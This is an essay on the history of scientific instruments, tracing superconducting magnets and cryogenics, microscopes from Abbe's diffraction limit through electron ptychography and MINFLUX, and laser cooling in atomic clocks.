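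In *The discovery of superconductivity*, van Delft and Kes (2010) reconstructed the events from Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's notebooks. The experiment on 8 April 1911 was mainly meant to test whether liquid helium could be moved into a separate vessel, but the team had put in a mercury sample just in case. At about 3 K, the mercury's resistance was practically zero. Later runs showed that the resistance vanished abruptly, within about a hundredth of a degree of 4.20 K, which no theory of the time could explain. Kamerlingh Onnes named the new state *superconductivity*. On the same day in April, the helium suddenly stopped boiling as it got colder. The team noted this without realising that the liquid had become *superfluid*, meaning that it flows almost without friction. Physicists in Moscow and Cambridge discovered superfluidity in 1938.

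Wire without resistance had an obvious use in magnets, because copper coils turn most of their power into heat and iron-cored magnets gain little once the iron saturates at about 2 tesla (T). In his Nobel lecture, *Investigations into the properties of substances at low temperatures* (1913), Kamerlingh Onnes discussed making strong magnets from superconducting coils, and he hoped to reach 10 T. In January 1914 he found that lead in liquid helium loses its superconductivity in a field of only 0.06 T. In a footnote added to the printed lecture, he reported the failure and wrote that discovering such a strange property made up for it.

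The *critical field* is the magnetic field above which a material stops superconducting. Superconducting lead, tin and mercury expel magnetic fields, which takes energy, and above the critical field the ordinary metallic state has lower energy. The *critical current* is the most current a superconductor can carry without resistance. In a lead wire the two limits are connected because the current produces its own magnetic field, equal to μ₀I/2πr at the surface of a wire of radius r. In a wire 1 mm thick, a current of about 150 amperes alone produces 0.06 T at the surface. Both limits fall as the metal warms towards its transition temperature.

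### Fifty years to a useful wire

In 1930 Wander de Haas and Jacob Voogd found that a lead–bismuth alloy kept some superconductivity at 2 T or more. Such alloys offered a way to build stronger superconducting magnets, but nobody pursued it. In 1957 the Soviet physicist Alexei Abrikosov explained how these materials, now called *type II* superconductors, differ from pure lead. Above a fairly low field, the magnetic field enters them as thin threads, each with a non-superconducting core, and the material between the threads stays superconducting up to a much higher *upper critical field*.

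A high upper critical field isn't enough to make a magnet, because a current pushes the threads of magnetic flux in the wire sideways, and their motion produces heat. Defects in the metal can hold the threads in place, so a good magnet wire needs the right defects as well as the right composition. The upper critical field depends mostly on the composition, while the critical current depends heavily on how the manufacturer works and heats the wire.

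In 1961 John Kunzler and colleagues at Bell Laboratories tested niobium–tin. *Superconducting Materials and High Magnetic Fields* reports that it stayed superconducting above 8.8 T while carrying over 1,000 amperes per square millimetre, and that this result prompted people to start building superconducting magnets. The compound is brittle, so they packed niobium tubes with powder, drew the tubes into wire and only then heated the wire to form the compound. In *History of Nb3Sn and Related A15 Wires*, Tachikawa and Lee credit a later method, which forms the compound inside bronze, with making stable magnets of 10 to 23 T possible. Niobium–titanium has a lower field limit, but factories can draw it into wire like an ordinary metal, and it became the standard material.

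Superconducting magnets took half a century to develop, and I think a big part of the delay was metallurgical. Liquid helium was also rare for much of that time, and Kamerlingh Onnes's early emphasis on purity probably misled researchers. He learned in 1912 that impure mercury superconducts too, but with the metals he tried, this seemed merely convenient.

### Three candidates for a closed link

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory near Geneva, uses niobium–titanium magnets at 8.3 T, cooled with superfluid helium at 1.9 K. Ordinary liquid helium at 4.2 K is cold enough for most niobium–titanium magnets. But Lebrun (2026) explains in *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators (1980-2000)* that at 8 to 10 T, the wire can carry enough current only below about 2 K. The superfluid also seeps into the windings and conducts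 heat about a thousand times better than copper. But it can't carry heat along kilometres of magnets, so a pipe of evaporating superfluid runs through each magnet's helium bath to remove it.

Researchers discovered superfluidity in helium vessels, and engineers later used it to build better low-temperature apparatus. Lebrun puts the change from laboratory curiosity to technical coolant at another half century after 1938. The first LHC study in 1984 also considered niobium–tin magnets at 4.5 K, so superfluid helium was not the only option. The LHC is no colder than Kamerlingh Onnes's apparatus of 1911. The improvement was in scale, from a small glass vessel to a machine that holds 135 tonnes of helium.

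Magnetic cooling is a better example, because a low-temperature measurement led to a colder refrigerator. The atoms of some salts act as tiny magnets, and how well they line up depends on the field divided by the temperature, B/T. Experimenters put the salt in a strong field while liquid helium carries off the heat this releases, then insulate the salt and lower the field. The alignment can't change without heat, so B/T stays the same and the temperature falls with the field, until interactions between the atoms stop it. In May 1914 the Leiden laboratory confirmed the theory behind this at helium temperatures, using gadolinium sulphate. Peter Debye and William Giauque separately proposed the cooling method in 1926, and in 1933 Giauque and Duncan MacDougall used the same salt to reach about 0.25 K.

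Giauque did this with a copper coil, not a superconducting magnet. Superconducting magnets matter more for cooling with atomic nuclei, whose magnetism is roughly a thousand times weaker than that of electrons. For copper nuclei at 1 K in a field of 1 T, the magnetic energy is less than a thousandth of the thermal energy, so the nuclei hardly line up. At 0.01 K and 8 T, it is more than half. Nicholas Kurti's group in Oxford first cooled nuclei this way in 1956, also with copper coils, and reached about 20 millionths of a kelvin. Superconducting magnets later made it practical to hold strong fields for the many hours that pre-cooling takes. The longest chain in this history therefore runs from liquid helium to superconductivity to strong magnets to lower temperatures, although in the last step the magnets only made an existing method easier to use.

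The third candidate is the *dilution refrigerator*. Helium has a rare light form, helium-3, besides the common helium-4. In 1956 William Fairbank and G. K. Walters found that a mixture of the two liquids separates below about 0.87 K into a layer rich in helium-3, which floats on a layer that is mostly helium-4. Moving a helium-3 atom down into the lower layer absorbs heat, much as evaporation does. Evaporation fails at very low temperatures because hardly any atoms have the energy to leave the liquid. The lower layer, however, still dissolves about 6.6 percent helium-3 even at absolute zero, so the flow continues. The ideal cooling power in watts is

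Q = 84 n T²

where n is the flow of helium-3 in moles per second. At one thousandth of a mole per second this gives 840 microwatts at 0.1 K and 8.4 microwatts at 0.01 K.

Heinz London suggested cooling by dilution in 1951, before anyone had seen the layers separate. He and two colleagues proposed a practical design in 1962, and a Leiden group built a working machine a few years later. The design depends on the separation, which was discovered in low-temperature experiments, so this link also passes the test. Laboratories then used dilution refrigerators to pre-cool copper for nuclear cooling, another closed link.

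### Wire for the Tevatron and for hospitals

Particle physicists and doctors paid for much of the progress in superconducting wire. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, built the Tevatron, which started in 1983 and was the first accelerator with superconducting magnets all the way round. Fermilab's first order was for 15,000 pounds (nearly seven tonnes) of niobium–titanium, and the machine took most of the world's production at the time. The finished wire was long enough to circle the earth 2.3 times. Robert Marsh of Wah Chang, the largest supplier of superconducting alloys, said that every later programme in superconductivity owed something to the Tevatron.

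Fermilab also credits the project with creating an industry that was ready to supply magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which makes pictures of the body with a strong, steady magnetic field. This claim is probably right about the wire supply, but Fermilab is describing its own machine, and hospitals were already testing superconducting scanners in the early 1980s. MRI became the largest commercial market for superconducting wire. *Niobium Titanium Workhorse Supermagnet Material* (2011) estimates that scans would cost about ten times as much without superconducting magnets.

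Large orders had the same effect on niobium–tin. Before ITER, an international fusion reactor project in France, the world made 20 tonnes of this wire a year, according to US ITER's *US Production of Miles of Superconducting Wire is Under Way*. Two American firms then made five tonnes a month each. These orders were outside inputs, since they paid for capacity and quality control, not for discoveries in low-temperature physics. Some of the benefit returned to refrigeration. Scanner makers wanted small electric coolers to reduce helium loss, and similar coolers now replace the liquid helium bath as the first stage of cooling in many dilution refrigerators.

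### Helium supply and the current machines

Low-temperature research has depended on outsiders for its raw material from the start. Kamerlingh Onnes got his first large supply of helium through his brother, a trade official in Amsterdam, who arranged a shipment of monazite sand from North Carolina. Four chemists spent months extracting and purifying the gas. An American maker of gas-lamp mantles later sent him more, until the First World War made helium valuable for airships. After the war he got some from the US Bureau of Mines, which had been preparing to ship helium from Texas natural gas to France. His Leiden laboratory was the only one with liquid helium from 1908 to 1923, so it did all the experiments that needed it.

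Helium-3 is harder to get. Almost all of it comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that governments made for nuclear weapons, and half of any stock of tritium decays in about 12 years. The supply therefore depends on decisions about warheads, not on refrigerator design, and a higher price does little to increase it. After 2001 the United States installed large numbers of radiation detectors filled with helium-3, and by 2009 there was a serious shortage.

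Magnets have become less dependent on liquid helium. High-temperature superconductors, discovered from 1986 onwards, stay superconducting in liquid nitrogen at 77 K, but Lebrun notes that this is too warm for magnets. At 20 K they carry far more current. MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems ran a large magnet made with these materials at 20 T and 20 K in 2021. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 14 watts to remove one watt of heat at 20 K, against about 70 at 4.2 K and 157 at 1.9 K. Engineers still use liquid helium for the strongest fields. In September 2025 a Chinese group in Hefei reported 35.1 T from an entirely superconducting magnet, with a high-temperature coil inside conventional superconducting coils.

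Quantum computers are now a major reason to build dilution refrigerators. Many quantum computers store information in superconducting circuits that work at around 5 gigahertz, and one quantum of energy at that frequency corresponds to 0.24 K. At 0.02 K, the chance that heat has excited such a circuit is only about six in a million, whereas at 1 K heat would excite it constantly. Larger machines need more cooling power and so, by the formula above, a larger flow of helium-3. In September 2025 Bluefors, a Finnish maker of these refrigerators, agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres of helium-3 a year, starting in 2028, from Interlune, an American company that plans to extract it from the soil of the Moon.

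## Case history: microscopes and the diffraction limit

Low-temperature physicists went lower by switching methods each time one stopped working. Microscope builders instead faced a single barrier, caused by the wave nature of light, that held for sixty years. Microscopes count here as one kind of instrument whether they use light, electrons or a moving needle, since they all show details too small for the eye. This definition is generous, so an improvement that fails the closed-link test even under it did come from outside. Sizes are in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and picometres (pm, thousandths of a nanometre). Atoms in a solid are usually 0.1 to 0.3 nm apart.

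### Abbe's limit

Until the 1870s, microscope makers worked mostly by trial and error. Carl Zeiss, an instrument maker in Jena, opened his workshop for several years to Ernst Abbe, a local physicist who wanted to calculate the lenses in advance, as telescope makers already did. Abbe reported in *Beiträge zur Theorie des Mikroskops und der mikroskopischen Wahrnehmung* (1873) that this had worked. Zeiss's staff measured the optical properties of every piece of glass, and Abbe calculated every curvature and thickness. In the process, he found that the existing theory of the microscope left out something important.

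Fine structure, such as the lines on the shell of a diatom (a microscopic alga), splits the light that passes through it. One beam goes straight on and others leave at an angle, which gets larger as the lines get closer together. Abbe could see these beams as separate patches of light when he looked down the open tube of a microscope. He showed that the lines appear in the image only because the beams meet again there and interfere. If the lens catches only the straight beam, the image has no lines, however well the glass is ground.

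The limit follows from this. Let d be the spacing of the lines, λ the wavelength, and n the refractive index of whatever lies between specimen and lens. The first diffracted beam leaves at an angle θ, where n·d·sin θ = λ. A lens catches beams up to some largest angle α, and n·sin α is its *numerical aperture*, NA. If the light comes straight up, the lens catches the diffracted beam only when d is at least λ/NA. Slanting light does better, because the straight beam can enter at one edge of the lens and the diffracted beam at the opposite edge. This allows twice the spread, so the smallest visible spacing is

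d = λ / (2 NA)

For green light of 550 nm and a good modern lens with an NA of 1.4, this gives 196 nm, or about 200 nm.

Abbe stated the rule in words. He concluded that no microscope would resolve detail much smaller than half the wavelength of blue light, and that the best lenses had already reached that limit with the finest diatoms and ruled test plates. Enlarging an image more than about 800 times could therefore add no detail, and he dismissed English reports of wonderful results with extremely strong lenses. He also warned that a sharp image need not look like the specimen. Seven interfering beams would produce the famous hexagons on one diatom, for example, from any structure with the right spacing, whether bumps, pits or something else. Others were close to the same result, and a slide in Hell (2014), *Nanoscopy with Focused Light*, lists Émile Verdet (1869) alongside Abbe, Hermann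 von Helmholtz and Lord Rayleigh.

Abbe's work passes the closed-link test, since he learned from microscopes how they form images and Zeiss used that knowledge to build better ones. The wave theory of light was an outside input. But the main result of this loop was a limit on how far microscopes could improve. In *Bericht über die wissenschaftlichen Apparate auf der Londoner internationalen Ausstellung*, an 1878 volume by Abbe, Kronecker and colleagues, Abbe expected further gains from better theory, workmanship and glass, but predicted that natural barriers would defeat any fundamentally different approach. He had been a little more careful in the 1873 paper, making an exception for factors entirely outside his theory.

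### Electrons, by way of the power grid

The exception came out of work on cathode rays. In 1928 Ernst Ruska, an engineering student in Berlin, joined a small group under Max Knoll that was improving the cathode-ray oscillograph, an instrument for recording very fast electrical events on power lines. The group had to use a magnetic coil to concentrate the electron beam into a small, bright writing spot. As Ruska (1986) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Electron Microscope and of Electron Microscopy*, Hans Busch in Jena had calculated that a short coil focuses electrons as a convex lens focuses light, and that the current in the coil sets the focal length. Busch could check this only against his own sixteen-year-old measurements, which disagreed badly with it.

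Ruska tested the theory again, got better agreement, and in 1929 recorded sharp images of a 0.3 mm hole. In 1930 he looked for an electric lens that would be easier and cheaper to make. He wrongly concluded that a design of Knoll's could not focus electrons, found his own alternatives impractical, and went back to magnetic lenses. In April 1931 he put a second coil behind the first and magnified a metal grid about 17 times. This first electron microscope performed far worse than a magnifying glass costing a few marks.

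According to Ruska, neither he nor Knoll had heard of Louis de Broglie's 1924 theory that electrons behave as waves when they built the electron microscope. The theory is often assumed to have led to the microscope, and a caption on Google Arts & Culture lists it among the things that enabled them to build it. They had hoped that electrons were extremely small. When Ruska learned of the theory in the summer of 1931, he was very disappointed, because it meant that a wavelength would limit this microscope too. He cheered up once he had calculated that the waves were about 100,000 times shorter than those of light. Ruska also says that Busch never drew the practical conclusion that a coil could image an object, whereas according to the biography of Abbe on MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, Busch foresaw the electron microscope on the basis of Abbe's theory.

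Abbe's theory later proved useful for electron microscopes. In 1932 Knoll and Ruska put the electron's wavelength into his formula. At 75,000 volts the wavelength is about 4.3 pm, over 100,000 times shorter than that of green light. Their lenses had an aperture of only 0.02, which cancelled most of this advantage. Dividing 4.3 by 0.02 gives a predicted resolution of roughly 220 pm, about a thousand times finer than the light microscope's. Most experts thought this unattainable, but microscopes reached it some forty years later.

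In 1933, on a grant of 100 marks a month, Ruska built a second instrument that magnified 12,000 times and showed finer detail than any light microscope. Thin specimens scattered enough electrons to give contrast but absorbed few, so they heated up much less than he had feared. Friedrich Krause later used the same instrument to photograph a diatom. Ruska, his brother Helmut and Bodo von Borries took three years to find a sponsor. A medical professor's letter about the causes of disease persuaded Siemens, which delivered its first production model in 1939.

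Some later improvements to the electron microscope fixed faults that its own images had revealed. In 1954 Siemens brought out a microscope that kept the specimen cool by illuminating only the tiny region under study, but its images went dark within seconds. Ruska's team found that leftover hydrocarbon vapour in the vacuum was condensing on the cooler specimen and forming a layer of carbon. They solved this by surrounding the specimen with surfaces cooled by liquid air, so that the vapour condensed there instead.

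### Lenses that always blur

Magnetic lenses needed such a narrow aperture because of *spherical aberration*, in which rays through the outer part of a lens focus too early. Makers of glass lenses cancel it by adding a diverging lens. In 1936 the German physicist Otto Scherzer proved that this doesn't work with ordinary electron lenses. Any round lens with a steady field and no electric charge in the beam's path has spherical aberration of the same sign, so a second one adds to the blur.

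The trade-off is easy to calculate. Aberration spreads a point by roughly Cα³, where α is the aperture angle and C a constant of the lens, of the order of a millimetre. Diffraction spreads it by about λ/α. A wider aperture reduces the second and increases the first, and the best compromise is where the two are equal, at

d ≈ C^(1/4) λ^(3/4)

The quarter power is the discouraging part. Someone who made a lens with sixteen times less aberration would see only twice as finely.

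Scherzer's proof covers round lenses, and in 1947 he suggested ways to get past it. Magnets with four, six or eight poles are not round, and a suitable arrangement of them produces aberration of the opposite sign. For decades these *correctors* made images worse, because each extra magnet added misalignments that an operator could not fix by hand. Maximilian Haider, Harald Rose, Knut Urban and their colleagues published the first clear improvement in 1998, and in 2002 Philip Batson, Niklas Dellby and Ondrej Krivanek made a beam narrower than 100 pm. By then computers could work out the remaining errors from test images and adjust the magnets. *Electron ptychography achieves atomic-resolution limits set by lattice vibrations* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) puts the best results with correctors below 50 pm, though only in extremely favourable conditions.

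*Ptychography* relies on computation more than on better lenses. A detector records a wave's strength but not its phase (where in its cycle it arrives), and without the phase, the specimen cannot be calculated directly from the pattern. Walter Hoppe proposed a way round this in the 1960s. In the modern version, the microscope moves a small beam across the specimen in overlapping steps and records a whole diffraction pattern at each one. Since neighbouring patterns share part of the specimen, a computer can search for the one specimen that fits them all while also solving for the shape of the beam, including lens errors. The patterns also record electrons scattered well outside the lens's aperture, so the resolution can go far beyond the limit the aperture imposes, as Clark and Nellist (2025) explain in *Electron Ptychography*.

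By 2018 resolution had reached 39 pm, but only in sheets one or a few atoms thick. In thicker samples electrons scatter several times, so Chen and colleagues treated a crystal of praseodymium scandate 21 nm thick as a stack of 42 slices and reconstructed each one. Their image clearly separated pairs of praseodymium atoms 59 pm apart. The total blur at these atoms was 28 pm, and the atoms' vibration at room temperature would have caused 23 pm on its own. The squares of independent blurs add, so the instrument contributed about √(28² − 23²) = 16 pm. The atoms' vibration therefore blurred the image more than the microscope did, and it soon became a subject of study in *Electron Ptychography Reveals Correlated Lattice Vibrations at Atomic Resolution* (2023).

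The slicing method is partly a closed link, because John Cowley and Alexander Moodie worked it out in the 1950s to explain how electrons scatter in crystals. The fast detectors and the computers were outside inputs. Ptychography also does some of the corrector's job. *PtyRANNOSAUR* (2026), which proposes neural networks to speed up the reconstruction, cites a 2024 resolution of better than 50 pm in a microscope with no corrector. *Surface morphology and thickness variation estimation of zeolites via electron ptychography* (2025) cites a paper on an information limit of 15 pm, the finest detail that leaves any trace in the data. This limit does not mean that the microscope can separate two atoms 15 pm apart, and no two atoms are that close.

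### A microscope without a lens

In 1981 Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built the *scanning tunnelling microscope* at IBM's laboratory near Zurich. They had wanted to examine very thin insulating films, for which there was no good tool. They shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics with Ruska (Molecular Expressions, *Ernst August Friedrich Ruska*).

The instrument holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a conducting surface and applies a small voltage. In classical physics no current should cross the gap, but electrons behave as waves that extend slightly beyond the metal, so a few get across. This is *tunnelling*. The current falls off with the width of the gap, s, as

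I ∝ exp(−2κs), with κ = √(2mφ)/ħ

where m is the electron's mass, φ the energy needed to pull an electron out of the metal and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. For φ = 4 electronvolts, widening the gap by 0.1 nm cuts the current about eightfold. If one atom sticks out at the end of the tip, atoms a quarter of a nanometre further back each carry less than one percent as much, so in effect the microscope feels the surface with a single atom. As the tip moves sideways, a control circuit raises or lowers it to keep the current constant, and a computer turns the heights into a picture.

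Abbe's argument is about a lens that collects waves some distance from the specimen. The scanning tunnelling microscope doesn't focus anything, and its sharpness depends on the tip and the gap between the tip and the specimen. It works only on surfaces, and only on ones that conduct. The physics of tunnelling dates from 1928, and the difficulty was holding the gap steady to about a hundredth of a nanometre. Binnig and Rohrer worried so much about vibration that they floated their first version on magnets above a bowl of superconducting lead, cooled with liquid helium. The helium and the superconductor came from low-temperature research and the theory from quantum mechanics, so very little of this microscope came from earlier microscopes.

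### Switching molecules off

Electron microscopes and scanning probe microscopes can't image the inside of a living cell, so biologists still wanted sharper light microscopes. They label the molecules that interest them with *fluorophores*, molecules that absorb light of one colour and soon give off light of another. Two fluorophores closer together than 200 nm blur into one spot if they glow at the same time, but they can be made to glow at different times.

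In 1994 Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed *stimulated emission depletion* (STED), and Hell demonstrated it in 1999, according to the Max Planck Institute for Multidisciplinary Sciences in *About Stefan Hell's research*. One laser excites the fluorophores in a spot about 200 nm wide. A second laser, shaped like a doughnut, forces the excited molecules it hits to give up their energy at once at a wavelength that a filter removes. Only molecules near the dark centre still glow. The doughnut is itself a blurred, diffraction-limited shape, but its intensity grows as the square of the distance from the centre, so a stronger beam switches molecules off closer in. The limit becomes

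d = λ / (2 NA √(1 + I/Is))

where I is the intensity of the doughnut beam and Is the intensity at which it switches off roughly half the molecules. At I/Is = 100 the square root is about 10, so 196 nm shrinks to about 20 nm. Nothing in the formula sets a smallest d. In practice, seeing ten times more finely takes a hundred times more light, which destroys fluorophores and harms cells. Early set-ups reached 80 nm and later ones about 10 nm, according to *Biofilm Analysis by Confocal Microscopy*. Physicists have reached 2.4 nm with light-emitting defects in diamond, which survive very bright light.

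In *single-molecule localisation*, which Eric Betzig and others demonstrated in 2006, the microscope lights up only a few fluorophores at a time, so that their blurred spots do not overlap. Each photon from a molecule lands at random within its spot, and averaging the positions of N photons locates the molecule with an error of about σ/√N, where σ is the spread of the spot. If σ is 100 nm, a hundred photons give an error of 10 nm and ten thousand give 1 nm. The microscope then switches these molecules off, lights up others, and builds the picture over thousands of camera frames. The error shrinks only with the square root of N, and most fluorophores fail long before they emit enough photons for the highest precision. Commercial instruments routinely locate a molecule to within 10 to 20 nm.

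MINFLUX, which Hell's group introduced in 2017, gets more information about a molecule's position from each photon. It uses a doughnut-shaped beam to excite the molecule rather than silence it, so a molecule at the dark centre gives off no light. The microscope can place the dark centre first on one side of the molecule and then on the other, a distance L apart, and compare the two photon counts. For a molecule midway between these positions, the error is L/(4√N), where N is the total number of photons counted. With L = 50 nm and a hundred photons, the error is about 1.3 nm. The microscope can then move the beam to the estimated position, make L smaller and measure again, much as gas thermometry fed a corrected temperature back into its own formula. *On‐Target Photoassembly of Pyronin Dyes for Super‐Resolution Microscopy* reports that MINFLUX typically needs about a hundredth of the photons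 that a camera needs for the same precision.

*Super-resolution microscopy* describes how, in 2024, Steffen Sahl and colleagues measured distances as small as 1 nm within single molecules, using protein chains of known length as a ruler. Until recently, MINFLUX too needed neighbouring molecules to light up one after the other. In July 2026 Hensel, Schwarz and colleagues showed in *Uninterrupted optical resolution of identical point scatterers undergoing nanometric changes in distance* that MINFLUX can follow the distance between two identical molecules that both glow all the time, with a time resolution of a millisecond or less. This could let biologists watch a protein change shape as it works.

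### Were fluorescent proteins a closed link?

Localisation in cells relied heavily on fluorescent proteins, which a cell can make if it has the right gene. Osamu Shimomura isolated the first, green fluorescent protein, from a jellyfish in 1962 while researching how the animal makes light. Douglas Prasher copied its gene in 1992, and in 1994 Martin Chalfie showed that bacteria and worms with the gene glow green. None of this biochemistry and genetics depended on a sharper microscope, so the protein counts as an outside input on the closed-link test.

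W. E. Moerner detected a single molecule in 1989, by its absorption of light in a crystal cooled with liquid helium. In 1997 he and his colleagues watched single molecules of a modified green protein under a fluorescence microscope. They saw the molecules blink and go dark, and found that light of another colour could revive them. In 2002 George Patterson and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz made a version that stays dark until a flash of violet light turns it on, and Betzig worked with them on the 2006 microscope. A microscope had therefore helped to reveal the switching that the next microscope used. I would count this as a closed link for localisation, although the protein, the lasers and the cameras all came from outside microscopy.

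### Why the escapes took so long

| Route past the limit | Underlying physics | First instrument | Best result reported by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron lenses | Electron 1897, lens theory 1927 | 1931, sharper than light in 1933 | Below 50 pm, with correctors |
| Electron ptychography | 1960s | 39 pm in thin sheets in 2018 | About 16 pm of blur from the instrument |
| Tunnelling | 1928 | 1981 | Single atoms on a surface |
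| STED | Stimulated emission 1917 | 1999 | About 10 nm, or 2.4 nm in diamond |
| Localisation | Single molecules 1989 | 2006 | 20 to 30 nm |
| MINFLUX | As for localisation | 2017 | 1 to 3 nm |

The figures in the last column measure slightly different things. An electron microscope shows all the atoms in a thin slice, while the fluorescence methods show only the labels, which are each about a nanometre across.

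Most of the sixty years between Abbe's limit and Ruska's second microscope passed before the necessary physics was known. Nobody knew of the electron until 1897, and the first instrument came four years after Busch published his lens theory. Correctors were held up by engineering. Scherzer had explained the problem and suggested solutions by 1947, but it took another half century for computers and stable electronics to make them work. Tunnelling microscopy was also delayed by about fifty years, until someone could control a gap a few atoms wide.

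The delay in light microscopy is harder to explain. Physicists had the theory of stimulated emission from 1917 and lasers from 1960, but Hell and Wichmann made their proposal only in 1994. Hell (2015), in an abstract also titled *Nanoscopy with focused light*, says that for more than a century people widely accepted that no lens-based light microscope could see details smaller than about half a wavelength. He has an interest in this account because it makes his own idea look bolder. Lasers and dyes also improved a great deal between 1960 and 1994, which may explain part of the delay. Still, the dates fit his account fairly well. Abbe was right about the limit for a specimen that glows all at once, and the proposal probably took so long because few people asked whether the whole specimen had to glow at the same time.

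## Case history: lasers, cooled atoms and atomic clocks

Physicists studying how atoms absorb and emit radiation invented the laser, which Hell later used to increase the resolution of the light microscope. They also invented atomic clocks, which have become more than a hundred million times more accurate since 1955. Much of that improvement depends on what physicists learned with lasers and earlier clocks, so this case is the strongest candidate so far for an instrument loop. The closed-link test here treats all apparatus that measures or controls atoms with radiation as one kind of instrument, including clocks, the lasers that probe the atoms and the traps that hold them. This definition is broad, and some links pass the test only because of it.

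### Steering an oscillator with atoms

Every clock counts the cycles of an oscillator, such as a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Quartz crystals differ slightly in frequency, and each one drifts with age. Atoms absorb radiation at sharply defined frequencies that match the steps between their energy levels, and these frequencies are the same for every atom of caesium-133. In a caesium clock, a quartz oscillator controls a microwave source, atoms fly through the microwaves, and a detector counts how many have changed level. The clock tunes the microwaves just below the resonance and then just above it. If the counts differ, the oscillator has drifted, and a circuit corrects it.

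Let ν₀ be the frequency of the resonance, Δν its width and S the signal-to-noise ratio after one second. After averaging for τ seconds, the clock's rate typically wanders by a fraction of about

σ = (Δν/ν₀) / (S√τ)

A narrower resonance and a higher frequency both make a clock steadier, but a steady clock can still be wrong, because magnetic fields, heat and motion shift the atoms' frequency. To find a clock's accuracy, physicists measure each shift, correct for it and add up the remaining uncertainties. They state the result as a fraction of the clock's rate, so 10⁻¹⁰ means one part in ten billion, or about a second in 300 years.

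Slow atoms make better clocks because they stay in the radiation longer, and an atom that spends a time T there has a resonance roughly 1/T wide. Speed also shifts the resonance frequency. Phillips (1998), in his Nobel lecture *Laser cooling and trapping of neutral atoms*, names two causes, the Doppler effect and relativistic time dilation. Both blur the resonance of a gas because its atoms move at different speeds.

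In the late 1930s Isidor Rabi's group at Columbia University measured atomic resonances by sending a beam of atoms through one long oscillating field. Any unevenness in the magnetic field along the way smeared the resonance. In 1949 Norman Ramsey at Harvard replaced the long field with two short ones, separated by a gap. The first field puts each atom into a mixture of two energy levels, which oscillates at the atom's own frequency as it crosses the gap. The second field compares that oscillation with the applied microwaves. The width of the resonance is 1/(2T), where T is the time spent in the gap, and only the average magnetic field over the gap matters. Ramsey's method is an example of an instrument improving through the science it made possible, since he fixed a fault that beam experiments had revealed. The microwave equipment came from outside this work, largely from wartime radar.

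Louis Essen and Jack Parry built the first practical caesium clock at Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in 1955. An atom moving at 200 metres per second crosses half a metre in a time T of 2.5 milliseconds, which gives a resonance 200 Hz wide. Caesium's frequency is about 9.2 billion Hz, so reaching one part in 10¹⁰ meant finding the centre of the resonance to within about a two-hundredth of its width. In 1967 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the body of member states that decides on units, defined the second as 9,192,631,770 cycles of this caesium frequency.

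### Slowing atoms with light

Refrigerating the gas with helium doesn't help much. Phillips points out that helium atoms still move at 90 metres per second at 4 K, and that almost any gas cold enough for its atoms to move slower than one metre per second would already have condensed.

The solution came from the laser, which Theodore Maiman first built in 1960. Its forerunner was the *maser*, a microwave source that Charles Townes's group had made in 1954 with a beam of ammonia molecules. Harold Lyons of the US National Bureau of Standards had used the same ammonia resonance for an experimental clock in 1949.

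In 1975 Theodor Hänsch and Arthur Schawlow proposed cooling a gas with lasers, and David Wineland and Hans Dehmelt proposed the same for ions. The laser's frequency is set slightly below the atom's resonance. An atom moving towards the laser sees the light shifted upwards, closer to resonance, and absorbs more photons, each of which slows it a little. It then gives off a photon in a random direction, and over many photons these random kicks nearly cancel. For a sodium atom one kick is worth about 3 cm per second, so an atom from a hot oven needs around 30,000 of them. Since the random kicks never cancel completely, the theory predicted a lowest possible temperature, the *Doppler limit*:

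T = hΓ / 2k

where Γ is the natural width of the resonance in hertz, h Planck's constant and k Boltzmann's constant. For sodium Γ is about 9.8 million Hz, which gives roughly 240 millionths of a kelvin (microkelvin).

Steven Chu and colleagues at Bell Laboratories tested laser cooling in 1985. According to Laser Focus World's *Three physicists share Nobel Prize for laser cooling and atom trapping*, six laser beams held about a million sodium atoms in a small region at 240 microkelvin. The atoms moved as if through a thick liquid, so the group called the arrangement *optical molasses*. The temperature matched the theoretical prediction.

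### The temperature that was too low

In 1988 William Phillips's group at the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that year, measured the temperature of sodium molasses in a new way. *The Doppler limit*, a page from the Nobel Foundation, describes the method. The experimenters switch off the beams, and the cloud of atoms expands as it falls. The atoms glow as they cross a sheet of laser light, and the spread in their arrival times gives their temperature. According to NIST, the result was as low as 40 microkelvin, a sixth of the supposed minimum. Phillips at first thought his group must be doing something wrong.

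The theory mistakenly treated an atom as if it had only two energy levels. Sodium's lowest level is a group of sublevels, and laser light shifts the energy of each by an amount that depends on the light's polarisation. Where beams cross, the polarisation changes over a fraction of a wavelength, so a moving atom goes up and down small hills of potential energy. Claude Cohen-Tannoudji and Jean Dalibard in Paris, and Chu's group, by then at Stanford, showed that the light tends to move an atom near the top of a hill into a sublevel where it is at the bottom of one. The atom then has to climb again, and it loses speed with each climb.

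The old theory gave one lowest temperature for each kind of atom. In the new theory, the temperature is proportional to the light's intensity divided by the detuning, the gap between the laser's frequency and the atom's resonance. Experimenters could therefore get colder atoms by dimming the light and tuning it further from resonance, until the recoil from a single photon became important. In 1990 a Paris group, with Phillips as a visitor, cooled caesium to about 2.5 microkelvin, one-fiftieth of its Doppler limit.

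Laser cooling made the *atomic fountain* clock practical. Jerrold Zacharias at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tried to build one in the 1950s by sending uncooled caesium upwards and waiting for the slowest atoms to fall back, but he detected none. In a modern fountain, lasers toss a ball of cold atoms up through a microwave cavity, and they fall back through it. If they rise 30 cm above the cavity, the time between the two passes is about half a second and the resonance is 1 Hz wide instead of 200 Hz.

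The extra cooling mattered because it let many more atoms return through the cavity. Caesium atoms at the Doppler limit of 125 microkelvin drift sideways at about 9 cm per second, so the ball spreads by more than 4 cm in half a second. The opening in the cavity is only about a centimetre across, so fewer than one atom in a hundred would come back through it. At 2.5 microkelvin the ball spreads by about 6 mm, and more than a quarter of the atoms would come back through.

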